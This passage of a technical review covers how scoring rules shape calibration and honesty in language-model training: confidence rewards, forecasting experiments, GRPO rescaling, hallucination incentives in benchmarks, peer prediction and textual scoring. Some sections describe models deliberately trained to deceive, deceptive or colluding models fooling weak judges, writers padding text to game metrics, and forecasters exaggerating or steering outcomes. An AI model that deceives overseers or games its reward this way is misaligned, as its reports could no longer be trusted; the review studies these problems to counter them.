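| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The difference in HotpotQA accuracy between RLCR and the correctness reward is well within sampling error for 1,000 questions. The model trained on correctness alone was wrong on 37 percent of them, and its Brier loss and calibration error were both 0.37, exactly as they would be if it had reported full confidence in every answer. Its confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

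However, much of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA comes from stating lower confidence overall. A model with 62.1 percent accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have a Brier loss of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. The remaining gain reflects some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The RLCR model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69 percent of the time.

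On the other data sets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness reward but, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge, still large. They also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

They repeated the experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy as the correctness reward (72.7 against 72.9 percent). The classifier also reached 0.10 and was better than RLCR at ranking right answers above wrong ones. RLCR matched the classifier's ranking only after a short round of instruction tuning on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. That version had a calibration error of 0.08 on mathematics, but its accuracy on other kinds of question fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent, perhaps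 because the tuning overwrote some of what the model had learned earlier.

The reward seems to affect calibration more than the written analysis does. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

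Honestly reported confidence can also improve accuracy when a model answers the same question several times. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

### Rewarding confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log loss but avoids the incentive to answer wrongly. The model first writes an answer, which the training procedure then treats as fixed. It then writes a confidence from 0 to 10. Only this number receives a reward, which is ln q if the answer was right and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong, where q is the number divided by 10. The model therefore can't raise this reward by choosing a worse answer.

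Clipping q to between 0.001 and 0.999 makes a 10 count as 0.999. Because the model has so few numbers to choose from, it should state 10 rather than 9 only if its chance of being right is above about 98 percent. Under the Brier loss, the threshold would be 95 percent.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 86 percent of the time, up from 59 percent. A small classifier that used the model's internal activations had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.019, but gave the correct answer higher confidence only 82 percent of the time.

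Results on new tasks were mixed. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without further training. On commonsense questions it barely changed, from 0.282 to 0.293, although the ranking of right and wrong answers improved. The method also left larger errors in some other models, such as 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Damani and colleagues object that optimising only calibration can harm accuracy, because a model may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. They are right about rewards that train the answer and the confidence together. Under the Brier loss alone, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is equally high at p = 0 and p = 1. The objection does not apply directly to the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, because its reward never acts on the answer, and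 they found no notable loss of accuracy. But their method does not improve accuracy either, so a developer who wants both accuracy and calibration needs a separate stage of training or a combined reward.

### Forecasting real events

A model that forecasts news events can't choose an easier event, so any strictly proper rule can serve as its whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five such rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on questions such as whether a given candidate would win an election. Each question came with summaries of news articles from before a cutoff date, and the outcome became known 7 to 90 days later. The model wrote its reasoning and one probability, and the reward depended only on that probability and the outcome.

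Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), differ in how much weight they give to the farmers' thresholds c in Schervish's theorem. The weight is proportional to

c^(a−1) (1 − c)^(b−1)

with a and b given by the two numbers in the name. Beta(1,1) has the same weight everywhere and is equivalent to the Brier loss. Beta(2,8) puts its greatest weight at a threshold of 0.125, and Beta(8,8) at 0.5.

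Turtel and colleagues used 8,041 questions about events between July 2024 and January 2026, 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The event occurred in 28.5 percent of the test questions. They trained each model for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight responses per question, which is a little less than one pass through the training data. Each model then answered every test question five times. The table shows the results, with the log score expressed as a loss, so lower is better.

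| Reward | Brier loss | Log loss | Calibration error | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |

For scale, a forecaster who always said 0.285 would have a Brier loss of 0.204. Training with each of the five rewards produced a statistically significant improvement in Brier loss over the untrained model, which had stated high probabilities too often. Using a statistical model of forecast errors, Turtel and colleagues estimate that reducing such systematic bias was the largest source of improvement for every reward.

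The differences between the rewards are much less certain, because the main comparison used only one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the order on the Brier loss reversed. The log reward averaged 0.1651 and the Brier reward 0.1662. The three Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the gap of 0.0005 in the table means little. The log reward was still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, but the worst log run had a larger calibration error than the best Brier run.

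In the estimated split of forecast errors, one pattern held across the repeated runs: the Brier-trained models used more of the relevant information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random variation between forecasts. This split depends on the statistical model's assumptions, and the evidence comes from only three runs per reward on one data set.

Of the five trained models, only the log and Brier models did best on their own rule. All five should have done so if the rewards shaped the models mainly by emphasising different probabilities. The model trained with the Beta(8,8) score was the worst of the five on that score. The reason may be that the score's weight at 0.1 is more than a thousand times smaller than at 0.5, so the reward barely distinguishes between forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15, although many events in the data were improbable. Beta(8,8) is strictly proper, but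 a model can't learn much from differences that small in a short training run.

The five runs also used different amounts of computation. They had the same number of steps and responses, but the longest responses were about seven times as long as the shortest. Turtel and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the rewards. Multiplying a scoring rule by a constant leaves the best report unchanged but can change the size of training steps, so tuning the learning rate separately for each reward might change their ranking.

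Three of the five researchers, including Turtel, work for Lightning Rod Labs, and the company's proprietary software generated the questions. The other two are academics, one of them Philip Tetlock, known for his research on human forecasters. The company has an interest in showing that such training works, but no obvious interest in which scoring rule performs best.

### What rescaling does to the incentive

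Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Damani et al. and Turtel et al. both omit the division. Ye, Zhang et al. (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that the division can change which report training favours, even if the scoring rule is strictly proper.

Subtracting the average reward of a group of G independent responses from each response's reward multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which leaves its direction unchanged.

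Dividing rewards by their standard deviation causes trouble because the rewards may vary more for one outcome than for another. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.2, and half of the model's forecasts are 0.1 and half are 0.3. If it rains, the Brier losses are 0.81 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it stays dry, they are 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing by these standard deviations gives each dry day four times as much influence, relative to a rainy day, as it has under the Brier score.

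For large groups, Ye and colleagues show that the update is the one the scoring rule would give if each outcome k had a probability proportional to

p(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

where p(k) is the true probability, σ(k) is the standard deviation of the score across the model's forecasts when k occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, ignoring ε, rain gets 0.2/0.16 = 1.25 and dry weather gets 0.8/0.04 = 20. Training therefore pushes the forecast towards 1.25/21.25, or about 0.06, instead of 0.2.

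The distortion can compound. If the forecasts lie close together around some number m, the target odds in training are approximately the true odds multiplied by the odds of m. This holds for any smooth, strictly proper rule with two outcomes, because the weight function affects both standard deviations equally and cancels. If the true odds are 1 to 4 and m is 0.2, the target odds are 1 to 16. As the forecasts move towards that target, m falls and lowers the target further, so the model drifts towards certainty. The target equals m only when the true odds are 1 to 1, and even then training does not move m towards 0.5.

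Ye and colleagues credit Bereket and Leskovec with showing in 2025 that this division can cause overconfidence when there are two outcomes. With more outcomes, it can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training a forecasting model with and without the division, under both Brier and log rewards. With the division, the Brier and log scores both got steadily worse during training, mainly because the forecasts became too extreme. Accuracy stayed about the same.

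### Penalties and clipping

Turtel and colleagues also leave out the usual penalty for departing from a reference model, because it makes the model trade forecast quality against similarity to the reference. A strong penalty can preserve most of the reference model's miscalibration, though a weak one does little harm. Suppose the true probability is 0.2, and the reference model states 0.5 nine times out of ten and 0.2 once. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 higher for stating 0.5 than for stating 0.2. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of stating 0.2 by exp(0.09/0.1), or about 2.5, so the trained model would state 0.2 only 21 percent of the time. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 8,100, and the model would almost always state 0.2.

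Anything else in the reward that depends on the stated probability, such as a judge's approval, can move the best report in a similar way. Ye and colleagues prove that a penalty for badly formatted output leaves the optimum unchanged if some model can forecast optimally and also satisfy the format. But the penalty has to be large enough. If the reward is the log score and an unreadable response is penalized by only 0.5, a model that assigns an event a 50% probability would get a higher reward for writing nonsense than for stating 0.5, which earns −0.69. Turtel and colleagues give unreadable responses −8 under the log reward, which is lower than the roughly −6.9 that the worst readable forecast gets.

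That worst score is finite because they clip forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. With clipping, the rule is still proper, but it is not strictly proper for probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.0005 gets the same score for reporting 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.

Another way to avoid infinite losses does make the log score improper. Ye and colleagues consider a rule that leaves the forecast unchanged but scores it as if the outcome that occurred had been given a probability of at least 0.001. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.0005. If it occurs, the forecaster gets ln 0.001 whether she stated 0.0005 or 0. If it doesn't occur, she gets a perfect score for stating 0 and a slightly lower one for stating 0.0005. Stating 0 therefore has a higher expected score, but only by about 0.0005. With two outcomes, this gain is too small to matter much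 in practice. For their main results, Ye and colleagues use the Brier loss, which is bounded and needs no such adjustment.

### Missing information and misreporting

A forecaster can have a high loss because she missed relevant news or drew the wrong conclusion from what she read. Turtel and colleagues gave their models a fixed selection of news, so training could improve only how the models used it. Ye and colleagues trained an agent, AlphaBet, that also searches for articles and decides which to read. It forecasts the same event on several dates, and the reward for each forecast is its negative Brier loss against the eventual outcome.

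They compare three distributions. Write p for the best forecast from all the news published by a given date, s for the best forecast from only what the agent has read, and q for the forecast it states. For any strictly proper rule, the agent's expected loss exceeds that of the best forecast by

average of D(p, s) + average of D(s, q)

where D is the rule's divergence. The first term is the cost of missing information and the second is the cost of misreporting. This assumes that the agent has no access to news from after the forecast date.

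Suppose that, given the full news, the chance of an event is either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability, but the agent hasn't read the article that distinguishes the two cases. Its best forecast is 0.7, but it states 0.8. Under the Brier loss, the missing article adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected loss, and the misreport adds 0.1² = 0.01. The squared differences between 0.8 and the two possible chances are 0.01 and 0.09, which average to 0.05, the sum of these two amounts.

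A scoring rule therefore rewards useful research as well as honest reporting, without anyone having to grade the research. But a better total score could come from either or both. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the agent found before and after training and had several models forecast from each set. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, and tested on events from March to May 2026. The table shows the Brier loss summed over all outcomes, as in Brier's own figures.

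| Who makes the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Giving the untrained model the articles found after training lowered its loss by 0.016, and having the trained model read those articles instead lowered the loss by another 0.058. Nearly four fifths of the improvement therefore came from turning the same articles into better probabilities. Two models from other developers also forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, so the agent had not just learned to find articles that helped only itself. Without any articles, the trained model's loss was still 0.035 lower than the untrained model's, which suggests that part of the gain came from better estimates of how likely such events are in general.

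When the agent did its own searching, training reduced its Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised its accuracy from 41.6 to 50.5 percent. The agent was trained on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, most with forecasts on several dates. Training on one date per event reduced the loss only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, lowering the loss by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

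Letting the agent keep notes from one date to the next did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewarded each forecast separately, so the agent got no reward for notes that improved later forecasts. Even the best version did much worse than the crowd on the same events, with a log loss 0.40 higher on average.

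## When the labels are not the truth

A proper loss rewards a model for predicting the labels used to score it, whether or not they are true. If 30 percent of demonstrations repeat a misconception, the model with the lowest loss repeats it 30 percent of the time. Even with error-free data, cross-entropy trains a base model to guess at facts it cannot know, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also reward these guesses. Without trusted answers, researchers have scored models by how much their answers help predict other models' answers, or corrected one model with a better-calibrated one. These methods can encourage honest reporting, but they can't remove an error that all the models share.

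### Copying a misconception

Suppose demonstrators are asked whether humans use only 10 percent of their brains, and 70 percent correctly say no while 30 percent say yes. The table compares three models on new demonstrations from the same people.

| Probability of the wrong answer | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 2.07 |

A developer who picks the model with the lowest loss gets the one that is wrong most often. That model matches the data perfectly, so it sometimes gives other answers even though the first answer is always correct.

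A model may also compute which answer is right without giving that answer. Suppose half the demonstrations come from a medical site, where 5 percent repeat the misconception, and half from a chat forum, where 55 percent do. A model that distinguishes the two sources lowers its expected loss from 0.61 to 0.44. Training therefore rewards it for learning which writers tend to be accurate, and an internal measure of accuracy could help it do so across many questions. On the forum's prompts, the model would still repeat the misconception 55 percent of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models' internal activations carry information about whether a statement is accurate. The log loss rewards a model for using this information to predict the text, whether or not the text is accurate.

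In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of how much language models mimic human falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite it as evidence that models copy errors from their training text. They also cite later work in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the early results are a poor guide to later assistants. Preference training can reduce misconceptions because it amplifies majority views, but it equally amplifies any misconception that most judges believe.

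### Errors from error-free data

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce false statements even if its training text contained none. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and relate them to mistakes in the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Take a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution p contains only valid texts. In the simpler task, a coin toss decides whether to draw a text from p or to pick one at random from E, and a classifier must say which happened. Any language model q can act as this classifier by calling a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Write m for the classifier's error rate and e for the probability that the language model writes an error. Then

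e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between q(A) and p(A), and A is the set of texts above the threshold.

To prove this, count the classifier's mistakes. It rejects valid texts outside A and accepts errors inside A, so

2m = 1 − p(A) + (fraction of E that lies in A)

The model gives each error in A a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of errors that are in A is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. The other term in 2m, 1 − p(A), is at most 1 − q(A) + δ, where 1 − q(A) is the probability that the model writes a text outside A. Valid texts outside A contribute at most |V|/|E| to that probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors outside A contribute the remainder. The probabilities of writing an error inside A and an error outside A sum to e, so 2m ≤ e + |V|/|E| + δ.

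Suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone whose birthday was not in its training text. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, which makes m one half and δ zero. The lower bound on its error rate is then 0.9973, which matches its actual error rate, 364/365, to four decimal places.

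A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but then δ would be large. If 10 percent of the training texts on a subject say "I don't know", this model has q(A) = 1 and p(A) = 0.1, so δ is 0.9. Cross-entropy discourages such a gap, by the same reasoning as in the local-optimality theorem. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a number s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the expected log loss changes at the rate q(A) − p(A), so unless δ is zero, some value of s lowers the loss. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration that even a uniform distribution over all texts satisfies, but it is enough to make the bound useful. If training has removed the gap, the model's rate of false statements can't be much below twice its rate of misclassification.

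For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound implies that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This share estimates how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Countries' capitals appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong.

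The exact theorem subtracts several terms from that 20 percent, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, this term alone is 0.12, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8 percent. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18 percent. The theorem also assumes that each fact has one correct answer, chosen at random, and only one wording.

Errors can also arise when the data contain a clear pattern that the model can't represent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

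Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable for all models. A program with a calculator and a table of answers could avoid them by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would fit ordinary text badly, which is why Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, describe post-training as reducing hallucination but worsening calibration. Calibration here concerns how often the model writes each kind of text. A model that abstains on obscure birthdays loses this calibration but can still state accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

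### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give developers a reason not to. Like the correctness reward in reinforcement learning, they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, more than abstaining does.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which can favour confident, fluent text over accurate text.

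*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

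p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, a slip that the journal version corrects.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
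| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With this penalty, a model should abstain in the first two rows and answer in the last. In the third, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Without the penalty, the model should answer in all four.

One threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below that point, like the decision of a single farmer about his hay. Testing at many thresholds reveals more. The journal version uses an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining earns t. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is

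cq + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ + ½(2cq − q²)

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part in brackets is the reward that Damani and colleagues use for an answer with a stated confidence. Abstaining correctly at every threshold therefore requires the same knowledge as stating an accurate confidence, but the model never has to write a number.

Kalai and colleagues tested stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. To reduce hallucinations, they had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated penalties of 1, 3 or 9, the method improved every model's score. It also improved scores when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case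 the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

All four models were overconfident. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the method their scores at penalties of 3 and 9 were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

The experiment shows that stated penalties can make a useful method look better to developers. It doesn't show that models hallucinate less after years of such tests. The claim that accuracy scores make hallucinations persist rests mostly on an argument about incentives. In a talk that shares the preprint's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". Developers also have reasons to reward abstention that don't come from leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's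 guidelines already rank abstaining above giving a wrong answer.

Changing the stated incentives can also change a model's score without changing what it knows. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) therefore recommends reporting how often a model hedges and how often it is confidently wrong, alongside its accuracy. Stated penalties are meant to change how confident a model must be before it answers, but a reader who sees only the total score could mistake this shift for a gain in knowledge.

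The scheme is also awkward for long answers. A biography may contain thirty true claims and one false one, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that labelling it right, wrong or an abstention loses information. Penalties also need a grader that can recognise a wrong answer. In several of the ten evaluations the grader is a language model, which may accept a confident wrong answer.

### Peer prediction

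When nobody has a trusted answer, a developer can still compare answers with each other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) described peer prediction as a way to elicit honest feedback. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source, another is the target, and a separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer. The expert first assigns that answer a probability without seeing the source's answer, and then assigns it another after seeing it. The source's score is

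ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the source earns ln 3, or 1.10. If the answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The target earns nothing in that round, but the participants take turns in both roles and don't know which one they are in. The expert's score is the sum of the two log probabilities, so the expert does best by reporting the probabilities it believes.

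Suppose two models judge whether a proof is correct. Each concludes "yes" half the time, they agree 80 percent of the time, and the expert knows this. The expert starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 for whichever answer the source gives. If the target is honest, the source can expect these scores:

| What the source reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Its own conclusion | 0.19 |
| Always "yes" | −0.22 |
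| The opposite of its conclusion | −0.64 |

The source's report determines the expert's forecast of the target's answer. Because the log loss is proper, the best forecast is the one that matches the source's own belief about that answer, and an honest report leads the expert to that forecast.

Qiu and colleagues state as a theorem that honesty by every model is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by deviating alone, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Another equilibrium can give the same score, however. If both models in the example swap "yes" and "no", they still agree 80 percent of the time and their expected score is still 0.19. "Honest" also means only that a model reports the answer it computed. If every model has learned the same misconception, a model that contradicts it makes the others' answers harder to predict and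 loses points.

The theorem assumes that all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem drops this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are many participants and experts, their beliefs are drawn from the same population, and those beliefs don't differ too widely. The formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts when there are four possible answers, both of the theorem's limits on variation are set to 1, the tolerance is 0.1 and the chance of failure is 5 percent. For free text of up to a thousand characters, it requires over a million. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

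The experiments used far smaller groups. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers by peer prediction, using four participants, one told to deceive, and a single expert. The expert was SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. They used the scores to make 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the training used no ground-truth labels. It also worked better than asking a language model to judge the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

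In other tests, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and generally improved as the gap widened. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on the source, and a misleading source harms it more.

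The pattern is somewhat irregular. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 participants, the honest model outscored the deceptive one on 80 percent of questions when the Qwen2.5 expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44 percent when it had 3 billion, and 74 percent when it had 7 billion. Size alone doesn't determine which expert will work. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers, so a developer still needs some trusted labels.

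Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method just rewards agreement with an honest majority. They found similar trends with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. However, when at least two of four Llama participants were deceptive and the expert was Mistral-7B, deception scored higher than honesty. A 360-million-parameter expert was more robust, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorems don't cover participants that collude.

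Peer prediction is also a weaker guide to correctness than to honesty. The average score's correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 for the best peer-prediction expert and 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. When a capable judge is available and the models aren't trying to deceive it, asking the judge directly may be better.

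### Calibrating one model with another

A developer may have no ground-truth answers but have two models, one more accurate and the other better calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows when the better-calibrated model can improve the more accurate one.

In their example, a strong model forecasts a 10 percent chance that an investment will double on half of all occasions, and a 70 percent chance on the other half. A weaker model always forecasts 50 percent and is known to be calibrated, so the investment must double half the time. The strong model's forecasts average only 40 percent, so they can't be calibrated too. A trader could exploit this contradiction by offering each model bets it would accept, and would profit on average whatever the outcomes.

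The correction changes the strong model's forecasts as little as possible while removing the contradiction. Under the Brier loss, this means moving both up by the same amount, to 20 and 80 percent. Let a and b be the true frequencies in the two halves. The expected Brier loss falls by

½[(0.1 − a)² − (0.2 − a)²] + ½[(0.7 − b)² − (0.8 − b)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09

Since a + b must equal 1, the loss falls by 0.01 whatever the separate values of a and b.

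Kong and colleagues prove that such a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when no set of outcomes could make both models calibrated. The method can therefore leave severe overconfidence uncorrected. If the reference model always forecast 50 percent, and the strong model forecast 0 percent on half the occasions and 100 percent on the other half, the same outcomes could make both calibrated. The method would then change nothing, even if the true chance were 50 percent every time. A reference model whose forecasts vary from case to case can expose more contradictions between the two models.

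For language models, Kong and colleagues used base models to correct their instruction-tuned versions, since base models are often better calibrated. On three 8-billion-parameter model families and three multiple-choice benchmarks, this reduced the tuned models' calibration error by more than 40 percent and largely preserved their accuracy. The correction needs no labelled answers, but its guarantee depends on the base model being calibrated, or at least on its miscalibration being small relative to the gain. Checking that still takes some labelled questions. If the base model has learned a misconception, the correction would also move the tuned model towards that misconception.

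### Scoring free text

People often want reviews or explanations from a language model, and these come without stated probabilities. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to apply proper scoring rules to such text. It builds on ElicitationGPT, which Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline proposed in 2024.

The setting is a course in which students review each other's homework and an instructor's review serves as the truth. A language model first condenses the instructor's reviews into separate points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether each student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. A scoring rule grades each point, and the grades are averaged. Higher scores are now better.

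Suppose 40 percent of the homework has a correct base case. One of the rules in the paper gives these scores:

| Student's review | Base case is correct | Base case is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it correct | 1 | 0.17 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calls it wrong | 0 | 0.83 |

A student who hasn't looked at the base case has an expected score of 0.5 whichever of the three reports she gives, so bluffing doesn't raise her score. A student who checks and reports what she finds averages 0.9. The scheme remains proper if the language model is more likely to read a student's claim correctly than to invert it. Even if that condition fails, an uninformed student can't expect to score higher than she would by saying "I don't know".

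Many proper rules meet these conditions, but some emphasize different points than instructors do. Lu and colleagues therefore choose, for each point, the proper rule that best fits the instructor's scores. On peer-grading data, their rules fit those scores better than earlier rules. But their rules treat every student as either certain or uninformed, with no separate category for "probably correct". They also reward agreement with the instructor, so a student who notices the instructor's mistake and reports it gets a lower score.

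In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a writer can raise a text's score without adding information. They altered texts from seven data sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Deleting every other sentence should lower the score, while adding filler or exaggerating every claim should not raise it.

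Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to these manipulations. Scores based on mutual information were more robust. They measure how much a text helps to predict a reference text, much as peer prediction measures how much a source helps to predict a target. Rewriting a text without new knowledge of the subject can't increase its true mutual information with the reference. But a language model has to estimate that quantity, and a writer may be able to exploit errors in the estimate. The tests also counted a score as robust when a manipulation produced no statistically significant increase, so they could miss a small gain that might grow once a model trains on the score.

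## When a report changes decisions or outcomes

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report is sure to minimize the forecaster's expected loss only if the report affects nothing except its own score. A published forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts, and the forecaster may then lower her expected loss with a false report that makes the event more predictable. If a high reported probability also gets her permission to act, she may gain by exaggerating it. Competition between forecasters can remove the incentive to influence the event, and a stricter approval threshold can offset the incentive to exaggerate, but both remedies require strong assumptions. Whether a language model faces such incentives depends on how developers train it. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes can reward a model for influencing those outcomes, while training on past events does not.

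### Forecasts that change the outcome

A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the chance of what it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank. The higher the number, the more readers withdraw their money, so the forecast partly causes what it predicts. The LessWrong forum's page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* distinguishes predictions that make themselves more likely from those that make themselves less likely. The bank forecast is an example of the first kind, and a traffic warning that keeps drivers at home is an example of the second.

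Suppose a report of p makes the chance of a bank run 0.2 + 0.5p. The only report that equals the chance it produces is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. The Brier loss favors a different report:

| Report | Resulting chance | Entropy | Cost of misreporting | Expected Brier loss |
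|---|---|---|---|---|
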